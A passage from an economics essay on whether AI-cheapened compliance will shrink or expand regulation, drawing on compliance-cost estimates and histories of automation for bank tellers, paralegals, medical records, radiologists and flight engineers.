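One of Ohm's own examples shows how this could happen. EU copyright law lets people copy images from the web to analyse them as data unless the owner has opted out in a "machine-readable" form, which many experts took to mean a special file for web crawlers. In a case against LAION, a nonprofit that compiles lists of online images, a Hamburg trial court reasoned that ordinary written terms of use could count, because AI can now read them. LAION won on other grounds. Ohm cites the reasoning as proof that compliance has become easy, but under it anyone who collects images would also have a new duty to check the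 terms of every website, which no court would have expected of a human reader.

Legislators have added rules quickly even without such encouragement. SIEPR reports that California's reporting requirements grew by 400% between 2000 and 2025, to five times their original level. If AI cut the cost of each report by 80%, another 25 years of growth at that rate would cancel the saving.

Costs could even end up higher than before. Suppose a rule costs a firm $100,000 a year, $70,000 for paperwork and $30,000 for equipment. If AI makes the paperwork free, and legislators who have heard that compliance costs nothing add three similar rules, the firm will spend $120,000 a year, all on equipment. Ohm's definition lets legislators consider equipment costs, but his statement that compliance is "now basically free" makes those costs easy to forget.

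O'Keefe and Frazier answer that cheaper compliance also lets a society buy more protection for the same money. Suppose a town's restaurants spend $1 million a year on food safety records, which prevent 100 cases of food poisoning. If AI halves the cost, the town can keep the same protection and save $500,000, or it can extend the rules to food trucks and school canteens, spend the full $1 million and prevent 150 cases. The second choice is better if preventing a case of food poisoning is worth more than $10,000. The productivity figures would then make it look as though red tape had absorbed the entire gain.

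This reply depends on the extra rules doing some good, and on legislators being able to tell whether they do. Ohm himself worries that cheap compliance will encourage laws too complex for people to understand. The San Francisco supervisors had trouble following 362 pages that mostly removed requirements.

A public count of rules could help. British Columbia has kept one since it began cutting its requirements from their 2001 level, so voters can see what each government adds and removes. The Stanford team has drafted a model state law that would make reporting requirements expire automatically and require agencies to keep a simple record of each report's costs and benefits.

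## How much of the cost of slow sectors comes from red tape

Cheaper compliance would make people much richer only if compliance is expensive now. Andreessen's account of rising prices is right only if regulation is the main reason that hospitals, universities and homes cost so much. In most direct counts, compliance work takes up between 1 and 4% of labour. Estimates of the total harm that rules do to economic growth are many times larger, but they rely on crude measures of regulation. Among the slow sectors, the case that regulation raises costs is strongest for construction.

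### Staff time spent on compliance

To calculate their figure of 1.34% of the wage bill, Trebbi and Zhang started with O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation in about 22 short task statements. They searched all 19,636 statements for words such as "regulation" and "regulatory", and then for 34 looser terms, including "statutes" and "ordinances". They read the matches and removed false ones, such as tasks in which "codes" meant computer programming. They gave each of the remaining 829 tasks a score of up to 1, with lower scores for tasks that also served other purposes.

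The average score of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, gives the share of time its workers spend on compliance. Compliance officers have the highest share, at only 34%, partly because O*NET also lists other duties for them, such as maintaining equipment. Trebbi and Zhang applied these shares to wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

The 1.34% figure is an average across firms under the strictest definition. A broad definition, which includes tax compliance, gives 3.33%. Across the whole economy, the share under the strictest definition rose from 1.49% in 2002 to 1.59% in 2014. Spending on compliance grew by about 1% a year after inflation, roughly half as fast as GDP. Because Trebbi and Zhang used one fixed list of tasks for all years, their trend, like the OECD's, may not capture growth in the paperwork within each job.

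Firms with about 500 employees devote the largest share of wages to compliance, 47% more than the smallest firms and 18% more than the largest. Many rules exempt small firms, while large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. So AI may help mid-sized firms more than the very small ones that Ohm has in mind. But these figures leave out fees for outside lawyers and accountants, whom small firms probably rely on more.

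### How much compliance would have to grow

We can use these shares to calculate how much compliance would have to grow to cancel a gain from AI. Suppose AI makes all work except compliance 10% more productive. A firm that spends 1.34% of its labour on compliance has 98.66% left for everything else. With AI, it can produce the same output using 98.66 ÷ 1.1, or 89.7%, of its labour. Compliance would therefore have to grow to 10.3% of labour, nearly eight times its present share, to cancel the gain. If its share kept growing at the pace of 2002 to 2014, that would take about a thousand years.

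The table shows the share of labour that compliance would have to reach to cancel the whole gain.

| Compliance share now | AI makes other work 1% more productive | AI makes other work 10% more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34% (Trebbi and Zhang, strict) | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| 3.33% (Trebbi and Zhang, broad) | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| 20% (Morikawa, Japan) | 20.8% | 27.3% |

If AI raises productivity by only 1%, a firm would cancel the gain by moving one worker in a hundred to compliance. If Morikawa's Japanese survey is closer to the truth, compliance would need to grow by only about a third to cancel a 10% gain.

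The same arithmetic limits the gain from automating compliance. If AI did all compliance work at no cost and the staff moved to other tasks, output would rise by a one-time 1.4% under the strict definition or 3.4% under the broad one. Only the Japanese figure implies a large gain, of 25%.

Compliance costs also vary widely around the average. The most heavily burdened 0.5% of firms in the American data spend more than 10% of their wage bill on compliance. The data exclude schools, public administration and law firms, so they provide little evidence about some of the slow sectors that matter most here.

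### Paperwork hours

Federal agencies have to estimate how long their forms take to fill in, which gives a second way to measure the burden. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* describes a study by Joseph Kalmenovitz of the University of Rochester, who used these estimates to add up federal paperwork from 1980 to 2020. Americans spent 292 billion hours on 2.24 trillion forms, or about eight minutes per form. In an average year, this equaled 3.2% of all working hours.

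Much of this work is done at home. Individual income-tax returns alone took an estimated 2.7 billion hours in 2011. Trebbi and Zhang excluded these hours from the official total before comparing it with their own estimates. Their strict measure equalled about half of the remaining hours and their broad one 121%, and both rose and fell with the official series. Two quite different methods therefore put paperwork at a few per cent of American labour.

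Kalmenovitz's total works out to about 25 hours, or three working days, a year for each American, including forms that people fill in at work. Annie Lowrey estimates six working days a year. State and local forms, which Kalmenovitz's federal count leaves out, may explain part of the difference.

Dollar estimates of the cost of regulation vary more. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* cites a White House estimate that regulation costs American firms about $300 billion a year, and an estimate of $700 billion by some scholars. Trebbi and Zhang's highest figure, which adds equipment to broadly defined labour costs, is $289 billion for 2014.

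### Costs that no compliance officer records

A rule can be expensive when complying with it takes little time. If a developer borrows $10 million at 7% interest to buy a site and then waits a year for a permit, the delay costs $700,000 in interest, even if the paperwork takes only an afternoon.

Rules can also force a firm to build differently. Trebbi and Zhang count tools and equipment in their wider estimate, but not reinforced concrete walls or mine drains. They cite industry surveys in which labour makes up about 94% of compliance costs in the securities business but only 68% in manufacturing, so their measure covers these costs more fully in finance than in manufacturing.

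The cost of red tape is hardest to see when it stops a project from happening at all. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of automated track inspection on freight railways, which regulation has slowed even though the technology can improve safety and efficiency. They think agencies have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames officials more for approving something harmful than for holding up something useful.

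Adding up the costs of individual rules may also understate their combined cost. In remarks published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Stephen Miran argued that a firm can usually adapt to one rule, but that many rules together may block every way of adapting.

### Estimates of lost growth

The economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto tried to estimate that total in a 2020 paper. They used RegData, a database of how often words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" appear in federal regulations, with software estimates of which industries each passage affects. They put these counts into a growth model in which firms in each industry decide how much to invest in better products and processes. They estimated how investment changed as restrictions accumulated, then simulated an economy in which the restrictions had stayed at their 1980 level.

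Chaudhri and colleagues estimate in their model that additional federal rules slowed growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Without those rules, the American economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion. If the estimate is right, compliance staff account for only a small part of what regulation costs.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers used the figure as the cost of "excessive regulation" in *The Growth Potential of Deregulation* (2017), but the estimate covers all federal rules added since 1980, including useful ones. It also leaves out benefits that GDP does not measure, such as cleaner air. The economist Menzie Chinn, quoted in Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* (2017), also questioned the estimate because, in his experience, results from nonlinear equations like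 those in the model are sensitive to assumptions and starting points.

Counting words is a weak way to measure regulation. Trebbi and Zhang checked it against four major changes in American law:

| Change | Compliance share of wages | Count of restrictive words |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas firms gain environmental exemptions, 2005 | Fell | Rose |
| Drug makers face stricter manufacturing rules, 2008 | Rose | No clear effect |
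| Credit card issuers face new limits on fees, 2009 | Rose | No clear effect |
| Hospitals adapt to the Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Rose | Rose |

An exemption can add words to the rulebook while reducing the burden, which would explain the result for oil and gas. For drug makers, regulators probably acted partly through guidance, which firms follow although it is not part of the regulations. The Cato Institute (2020) raises the same objection and adds that the federal count leaves out state rules. But the number of businesses in a state explains 62% of the differences between state counts, so although California has far more restrictive words than Idaho, a typical Californian firm doesn't necessarily face that much more regulation.

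Random errors in a measure usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so these flaws alone don't explain a result as large as 0.8 points. A bigger problem is that the word count has risen for most of the period, and so have the average age of the population and the share of people working in services. If aging or the shift to services slowed an industry's growth, the model could wrongly attribute the slowdown to regulation. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) used the same database to test whether federal regulation explained the long decline in American start-ups and job switching, and found that it did not.

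The count also shows that the stock of rules changes slowly. McLaughlin (2026) finds that restrictive words fell by 9,751, or 0.87%, in a year when the Trump administration made deregulation a priority. Whether that was a large change depends on which words were removed.

Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, used an even simpler measure, the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which grew from 19,335 in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They estimated that the added rules had cut growth by an average of about two percentage points a year. According to Reason's *Federal Regulations Have Made You 75 Percent Poorer*, this implies that without the added rules GDP would have been $54 trillion instead of $16 trillion, and median household income $330,000 instead of $53,000.

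It is hard to believe that regulation slowed growth by two percentage points a year. According to Cato Institute's *Slow Motion Collapse*, real GDP grew about sevenfold between 1949 and 2005, or roughly 3.5% a year. Two more points a year would have made the economy twenty times its 1949 size by 2005. No country that already led the world in technology has grown that fast for half a century. Pages of regulation also grew especially fast in the 1970s, when oil shocks hit the economy, and the two effects are hard to separate using a single national series.

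*Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello, 2026) measures deregulation from news coverage instead of page counts. A language model read about 611,000 *New York Times* articles published since 1960 and scored how much each was about deregulation. Page and rule counts would treat an exemption for a single ship the same as the repeal of a major environmental rule, but newspapers write much more about the repeal. Unexpected rises in the resulting index tend to be followed by higher investment and GDP, and by a gradual rise in productivity over several years.

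This is reasonable evidence that deregulation can raise productivity, but much weaker evidence about the cost of all the existing rules, because newspapers cover major reforms such as airline deregulation, not the thousands of minor requirements that no one has repealed. A burst of deregulation may also come with other policies that business likes.

### Prices in health care and education

*Why Are the Prices So Damn High* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) tested whether cost disease or regulation better explains rising prices in 139 American industries from 1987 to 2016. Prices should have risen most where productivity grew slowly if cost disease was the cause, and where regulation increased most if regulation was the cause.

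The first prediction held, especially in industries that employ many graduates, but Helland and Tabarrok found "little evidence" for the second. The study's publisher, the Mercatus Center, maintains the RegData word counts and generally favours lighter regulation, so it might have hoped for a different result.

A test like this needs a measure of regulation for every industry. The usual measure, word counts, did badly in three of Trebbi and Zhang's four cases, and a poor measure would make a real effect harder to find. But Helland and Tabarrok also looked directly at schools, universities and medicine, where they expected to see administrative bloat if it was driving up costs.

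At public universities, administration accounted for between 15.7% and 17.0% of spending every year from 1980 to 2014, with no upward trend. The share spent on buildings and maintenance fell from 9% to about 7%, despite universities' reputation for building amenities such as climbing walls and lazy rivers. Public schools employed only about 0.4 principals and administrators per 100 pupils. That ratio seems to have doubled in the 1970s, but costs kept rising long afterwards. Most of the increase in school spending between 1950 and 2013 went to teaching, as real spending on instruction per teacher rose 2.6-fold and schools hired more teachers per pupil.

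Between 1980 and 2014, universities bought computers, databases and email, which should have helped office work more than lecturing. Administration could have become a smaller part of the budget, but its share stayed stable. That is what one would expect if administrators used the time they saved on new administrative work, though it would also happen if students wanted more advisers and counsellors.

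In health care, real spending per American rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. Physicians' real incomes tripled over that period and the number of physicians per person more than doubled, so real spending on physicians per person rose about sixfold. Malpractice payments were 0.12% of health spending in 2017. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that wide-ranging limits on lawsuits would cut health spending by about 0.5%, including savings from fewer tests that doctors order to protect themselves.

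Each office-based physician in the United States has 2.2 administrative workers, about twice as many as in Canada. Helland and Tabarrok accept that this makes American care more expensive, but not that it explains why costs have risen so much. Suppose administration cost $100 of the $1,000 spent per person in 1950. If the cost of everything else had only doubled, administration would have to make up 82% of today's $10,000, an implausibly large share.

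So administration can't account for almost all of the increase, but it could account for a good part. For example, if its share of spending had grown from 10% to 25%, it would account for about 27% of the rise.

Helland and Tabarrok also point out that Americans bought more schooling and medical care as prices rose, whereas people normally buy less of something when rules make it more expensive. The economist Arnold Kling suggests in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that price and quantity could both have risen because governments subsidise demand while restricting supply. But he also notes that health spending has risen at similar rates in most rich countries, which is hard to explain if American rules are to blame. Bryan Caplan objects in *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, published on Bet On It, that Helland and Tabarrok never tested whether prices rose faster in industries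 that depend on government money.

American patients pay for most cosmetic operations themselves, and an Econlib article notes that the price of plastic surgery rose by 32% while consumer prices overall rose by 47%. This suggests that subsidies and insurance push up prices elsewhere in medicine, but it is only weak evidence that licensing does, because plastic surgeons are as highly trained as other surgeons and need the same medical licences.

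Licensing could still play a part through doctors' pay, because limits on entry let doctors charge more. Real incomes tripled for physicians and nurses but only doubled for vets, dentists and lawyers, who need licences too. A licence alone evidently doesn't make a profession rich, since barbers need one in almost every American state and their real incomes hardly rose.

### Construction and land-use rules

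American cities and counties write most of the rules about what people may build and where, so counts of the words in federal regulations miss them. These rules are the most likely to have a large effect on a slow sector.

Cost disease can't fully explain what has happened in construction. In Baumol's model, productivity in the slow sector stays flat while other sectors improve, but in American construction it has fallen. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and their co-authors found that homes built per worker rose quickly from the 1940s until about 1970, then fell sharply.

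Glaeser and Gyourko's group blame land-use rules for keeping projects small. Suppose a builder could spend $2 million on standard designs and specialised equipment. That would add $4,000 to the cost of each house in a 500-house project, but $200,000 in a ten-house project. If zoning and neighbours' objections rule out the larger project, the builder has no reason to invest and stays small. Ordinary barriers to entry tend to produce a few large firms, so limits on project size better explain an industry full of tiny ones.

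The evidence that land-use rules made builders less productive rests partly on timing, and other things also changed after 1970. New houses became larger and safer, which the number of homes built per worker doesn't measure, and builders had already used much of the easiest land. Land-use rules also have defenders, since residents may value the light and quiet of their street. The costs fall largely on people who would have moved there, and they cannot vote in the town's elections.

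None of this would show up as compliance work, because nobody needs compliance staff for a housing estate that the zoning code forbids. Software that checks plans faster would also do little about it, because a builder limited to ten houses on a site would get permission sooner but still build ten.

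## What earlier technologies did to jobs in regulated sectors

Employment records from earlier technologies are more direct evidence of what institutions do to jobs than counts of rules and compliance hours. Flight engineers lost their occupation to automation, but only after decades of argument. Bank tellers kept their jobs for about forty years after the first cash machine and then began to lose them quickly. Paralegals and radiologists have kept theirs so far, and in medicine and finance new software came with extra staff.

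### Cash machines and bank tellers

The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, and the country now has more than 400,000. People who expect AI to leave most jobs in place often cite the history of cash machines. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI's effect on jobs as still in an "ATM phase".

*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that a branch in an average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

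With 35% fewer tellers in each branch, banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With only 43% more, the number of tellers in urban branches would have fallen by about 7%.

Nationally, the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). But total American employment grew by about 40% over the same period, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by about a fifth. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970. If the two counts are comparable, banks added about 200,000 tellers in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare, and only about 50,000 in the next thirty years.

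Many states also relaxed their limits on where banks could open branches in the 1980s and 1990s (Conversable Economist, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers*, 2015), so banks would have opened some of the new branches even without cash machines. If deregulation accounted for half of the increase in branches, the machines alone would have left urban branches with about 21% fewer tellers.

Since 2010 the number of tellers has fallen sharply. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) gives 472,000 for 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025, a drop of 28% in seven years. The Bureau attributes the decline mainly to online banking. Cash machines made each branch cheaper to run, but a customer who can deposit a cheque by photographing it has little reason to visit one. Photo deposit also required a change in the law. In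 2003 Congress gave a printed image of a cheque the same legal standing as the original, so banks no longer had to transport the paper originals.

The Bureau expects the number of teller jobs to fall another 13% by 2035. That is about 1.4% a year, much slower than the 4.6% a year since 2018.

### Document-search software and paralegals

Bessen thinks that tellers are one example of a common pattern. In Slate (2013), he writes that during the 19th century machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth, while the number of textile jobs quadrupled. This implies that people bought about 200 times as much cloth. Few services have that much room to grow, but legal work may have had enough room.

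In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the case. Paralegals used to sort many of these documents by hand, but software has done more and more of this work since the late 1990s. Bessen notes that paralegal employment kept growing anyway. It rose from roughly 190,000 in 2000 to more than 360,000 in 2023, according to official counts.

Court rules shaped how lawyers used the software. In 2006 the federal courts amended their rules to cover electronic records explicitly, and Chang's account of legal technology describes how parties had to hand over far more material. If software lets a paralegal sort documents ten times as fast, but a typical case grows from 50,000 documents to 500,000, the work takes as many hours as before. A lawyer also has to certify that the search was reasonable, so firms were slow to rely on software that chose the documents on its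 own. No federal court approved the method until 2012.

This growth shows that the software didn't eliminate paralegals, but not that it created jobs for them. Law firms may simply have moved work to paralegals from more expensive lawyers. Paralegals also interview clients, draft filings and prepare for trials, so those who stopped sorting documents still had plenty to do.

### Electronic health records

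In the United States, the HITECH Act of 2009 paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the government later cut Medicare payments to those that had not. The share of American hospitals with at least a basic system rose from less than one in ten in 2008 to more than four in five by 2015.

Adoption was therefore fast, but it is hard to find evidence that it saved time. Canadian researchers warned in 2005 that electronic records would probably not reduce the time doctors spend on documentation, according to *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, a study of American paediatricians. The study also cites earlier research that found doctors spent one to two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, and about half of their working day on them.

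Some of those estimates are probably too high. *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital* (Verma, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) used software to log 248 doctors in Brooklyn, counting only the minutes when they were typing, clicking or moving the mouse. The doctors averaged 3.8 hours a day on records, or 37% of their working time, while surveys had suggested four to six hours. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* reports observations of 23 clinicians across 211 appointments at clinics for American veterans. Records took up 35% of the average in-person visit, about eight of its 24 minutes.

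All of these studies measure the total time doctors spend on electronic records. The records added less time than that, because doctors previously had to write notes on paper. Changes in the notes themselves are more informative. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly three million notes from one American academic medical centre. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the share of text identical to the patient's previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

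These medians imply that a typical note gained about 240 words, about 185 of them copied and only about 55 new. Copying takes a doctor almost no time, but the next doctor to open the file has to find the new words among the old ones. In Verma and colleagues' study, reviewing patients' charts took up 38% of the time doctors spent in the records.

Payment rules had a lot to do with the length of the notes. *The future of medical scribes documenting in the electronic health record* reports that American notes are nearly four times as long as those in other countries, and attributes this to both software design and regulation. Until 2021, Medicare's fee for an office visit depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the doctor had written down, so a longer note could justify a higher fee. The new software made long notes easy to produce.

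Hospitals responded by hiring medical scribes, often students hoping to enter medical school, to follow doctors and write their notes. The scribes' trade body estimated that their number would grow from 20,000 in 2015 to 100,000 by 2020, according to *Medical Scribes in the Emergency Department*. Later articles give nearly 100,000 as the actual number, though they may be repeating the forecast.

*Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* puts the cost of a scribe at about $50,000 a year, so 100,000 scribes would cost $5 billion a year. It also cites a review of emergency department studies in which doctors with scribes saw 0.17 more patients an hour and received higher payments because their notes were better. If a scribe works 2,000 hours a year, each extra patient costs the hospital about $150 in scribe wages, which an emergency department can usually recover. Hiring scribes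 can therefore make sense for each hospital, even though the industry is paying people to operate a system that was supposed to save labour.

### Compliance software in finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, banks first dealt with new rules by hiring. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told shareholders in 2014 that it would soon have added about 13,000 people to compliance and control work since the start of 2012, or roughly one for every twenty employees.

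The best evidence on software comes from securities brokers. In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues (2022) studied a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that imposed stricter requirements on brokers that hold their clients' money or securities than on those that don't. They compared the two groups among 3,317 firms, for three years before and three years after the rule.

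According to Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, the affected brokers were 16% more likely to invest in compliance software and spent 24% more on information technology. Their IT-based compliance jobs grew by 10%.

The rule added work, and firms needed both software and people to do it, so the hiring does not show that compliance software creates jobs in general. Without the software, firms might have hired more people. To find out how software affects staffing for a fixed amount of compliance work, researchers would have to study firms that bought it when no rule had changed.

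Some of the spending had other benefits. To satisfy the rule, brokers had to improve their data, which they could then use in other software, such as customer relationship management programs. Customer complaints, complaints of employee misconduct and incidents causing at least $5,000 in damage fell by 4%. But Texas McCombs reports that the benefits went mostly to large firms. At smaller brokers, budgets rose by 30% and profits fell by 24%. Charoenwong and colleagues also found more acquisitions and a more concentrated market, so some people at small brokers may have lost their jobs because of the rule rather than automation.

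### Radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, because AI would soon do the work better. The US Food and Drug Administration began to clear modern AI tools for reading scans a year or two later, and by 2025 it had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology.

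Radiologists have done well since. Their average pay in the United States reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, 2026) reports that an ageing population and rising cancer rates have increased demand for scans beyond what the workforce can handle. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed for the article, compared medical AI to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

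Radiologists remain in charge of scans for several reasons. Dark Daily's *Radiologist Vacancies Remain High, Despite AI Advancements* mentions unresolved liability and models that perform worse in practice than in tests. American insurers generally pay for a scan only when a doctor interprets it, so a hospital that let AI read scans alone would risk losing its fee as well as being sued. Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

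Britain's Royal College of Radiologists surveyed the head of every NHS radiology department for its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* and found that 75% of departments now use AI. Among the heads whose departments use it to help interpret images, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. One radiologist said AI slowed stroke reports because it was often wrong and radiologists had to explain each mistake in the report.

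These are impressions, not measured hours, and the College is campaigning for more training places. Some departments had only just installed their tools. But 70% of heads of department who had added support staff, or shared tasks more widely among support staff, said productivity had risen, compared with 28% for AI. Only 11% of departments had tools that draft reports, the AI tools most likely to have reduced workload.

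The College also estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. By that estimate, each radiologist would have to become 47% more productive to close the gap, so AI could save a lot of time before any radiologist became surplus. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%. An AI tool that raised output by 10% over those five years would only have kept the shortage from getting worse.

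Demand alone may not protect radiologists' jobs, because the NHS does not always hire to meet it. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice as many as in 2024. Meanwhile they spent £362 million on outside firms, overtime and temporary doctors, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants. A hospital short of money could use AI to justify leaving posts empty even while patients wait.

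### Flight engineers

Airliners once carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and monitored the engines and fuel. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a detailed history of the job. In 1947 the DC-6 airliner entered service with a cockpit designed for two. That year President Truman set up an inquiry after a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft, and in 1948 regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

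The rule carried over to the first large jets in 1958. American airlines needed three people in the cockpit of the Boeing 707 and DC-8, but the military and foreign airline versions left out the third position. The American rule, more than the aircraft, therefore kept the engineer on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped its weight limit for two-person crews in 1965 and began setting the minimum crew by workload. It approved the DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Flight engineers kept their jobs on many aircraft anyway, because pilots' unions insisted on a third crew member and took each airline to arbitration. In 1970 arbitrators ruled that United had to fly its 737s with three crew members. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two, because Hawaii had light traffic and good weather. At Wien, an Alaskan airline,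 a strike over the third crew member began in 1977 and ended in 1979, after President Carter appointed a board to settle it.

When the FAA approved a new version of the DC-9 for a two-person crew in 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected again. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported that a deal with the government averted a walkout in March 1981. President Reagan asked a three-person task force to decide whether a two-person crew was safe. Its members were McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Drinkwater, a NASA test pilot, and Leaf, an air force general. They held ten days of hearings and rode in cockpits with two- and three-person crews.

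McLucas and colleagues found that aircraft with two-person crews had a safety record at least as good as those with three. By 1980 aircraft with two-person crews made 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and American airlines had no fatal accidents that year in more than four million flights. McLucas and colleagues did not claim that smaller crews had improved safety, and they noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. They concluded unanimously that a third crew member would not make the aircraft safer, including the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

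This changed what airlines bought. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had nearly ordered it with a third cockpit seat, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, and United stopped flying its 737s with three people in the cockpit in 1981. Flight engineers made up about 25% of flight crews in the early 1980s and 1 or 2% about twenty years later, according to a news story that a pilots' forum reposted as *History*. They kept working as long as the old aircraft flew, and the fall in air travel after the September 2001 attacks led airlines to retire many of those aircraft early.

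### What separated delay from displacement

The table compares the six cases. The middle column gives the date when people could first use each technology at work, though several kept improving for years.

| Occupation or task | Technology usable from | What happened to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | About 1970 | Little change from 1980 to 2010, then a 38% fall by 2025 |
| Paralegals | Late 1990s | Nearly doubled between 2000 and 2023 |
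| Doctors' records | Before 2009 | Tens of thousands of new scribes |
| Brokers' compliance | Early 2010s | IT-based compliance jobs up 10% within three years |
| Radiologists | About 2017 | Shortages in 2026 |
| Flight engineers | 1947 | Nearly all gone by the early 2000s |

Much of the difference between occupations depended on whether demand grew enough to offset the labour saved. For bank tellers, a 43% increase in branches nearly offset a 35% fall in tellers per branch. More flights could not save flight engineers' jobs, because the new aircraft did not need them. Unmet demand therefore protects workers only while each flight, scan or lawsuit still requires some of their labour.

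It also matters whether the organisation that pays for the technology keeps the savings. An airline that flew with two people in the cockpit saved the full cost of the flight engineer on every flight. In American medicine, the government paid for the software, Medicare rewarded long notes, and doctors lost time writing them. Nobody had both the power to shorten the notes and a strong financial reason to do it. Brokers bought compliance software mainly because the SEC required better controls, not to save labour.

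Liability helps protect a worker's job when someone can be held responsible for each individual decision. A radiologist who misses a tumour can be sued over that one scan, and the hospital has no official finding that AI alone would have been good enough. By contrast, an airline that flew with two pilots was following the accepted standard once the FAA had certified the aircraft for two and a presidential panel had endorsed the decision.

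The history of flight engineers also shows that a single clear decision can settle a staffing dispute. The FAA allowed two-person crews from 1965, but until 1981 unions, airlines and arbitrators reopened the question for each carrier. The 1981 report settled it for all of them, including for aircraft that had not yet flown. In radiology, by contrast, regulators have cleared hundreds of tools, most of which do one narrow task, but no American decision lets hospitals do without radiologists.

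Banks did not need a regulator's approval to cut tellers, because the law did not require them to employ any. They could cut these jobs as soon as customers stopped coming. Such approval matters mainly in occupations where a rule or a contract requires a person to be there.

### How far the cases support a forecast for AI

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. The four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, and in these cases they mostly occurred together. Flight engineers, for example, worked for airlines that kept the savings, had an official ruling against them and gained nothing from rising demand, so their history cannot show which of these mattered most.

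These cases are also not a random sample. Economists know about tellers because the story is surprising. Lift operators, whose jobs Brookings lists among those that disappeared, get less attention because people expect machines to replace workers. The result can also depend on which occupation is counted. As electronic records spread, the number of scribes grew rapidly, but the number of medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation, fell.

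Even a random sample of six occupations would not tell us much. If none of the six had lost most of its jobs within ten years of the technology becoming usable, that would still be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with up to 39% of occupations losing most of their jobs that quickly.

Conclusions about job losses also depend on when they are drawn. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in 1997, described a banking industry whose employment had peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 and then shrunk while the rest of the economy was hiring. Tellers seemed to have survived by 2010, but by 2025 they had lost more than a third of their jobs. Radiologists are now about nine years into their case, a stage at which paralegals and tellers had no reason to worry either.

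Autor and Bessen, the economists who made the bank teller story famous, draw limited conclusions from it. Autor warns against treating it as typical, and points out that a teller who could count cash but not sell loans would have struggled even while total employment held up. Bessen argues only that automation "can and often does" increase employment, according to Quality Digest.

AI could change jobs faster than these technologies did. Cash machines did much the same few tasks for decades, which gave banks time to find other work for tellers. An AI system that learns to read scans may soon learn to draft the report, and then to answer the referring doctor's questions. New versions also reach customers over the internet, whereas airlines had to wait for old aircraft to wear out.

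The cases do give good reason to doubt forecasts, such as Hinton's, that go straight from what a machine can do to how many jobs will disappear. They also suggest what to watch for in a particular occupation, which for airline pilots is whether regulators will certify an airliner for a single pilot. ALPA opposes this and says it accepted two-person crews only after rigorous tests had proved them safe. In its submissions to the 1981 task force, the union had conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary, and this happened sooner than it wanted. If regulators did approve single-pilot airliners, copilots would probably lose their jobs over about twenty years, as airlines replaced their fleets.

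A comparable ruling in medicine might let hospitals rely on AI alone to clear normal chest X-rays. Hospitals could act on it within months, because they would need only new software. Britain has nearly a third fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, so the first effect there would probably be shorter waits for patients. In a country with enough radiologists, the first effect could be fewer jobs.

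## Whether cheaper paperwork is already producing more paperwork

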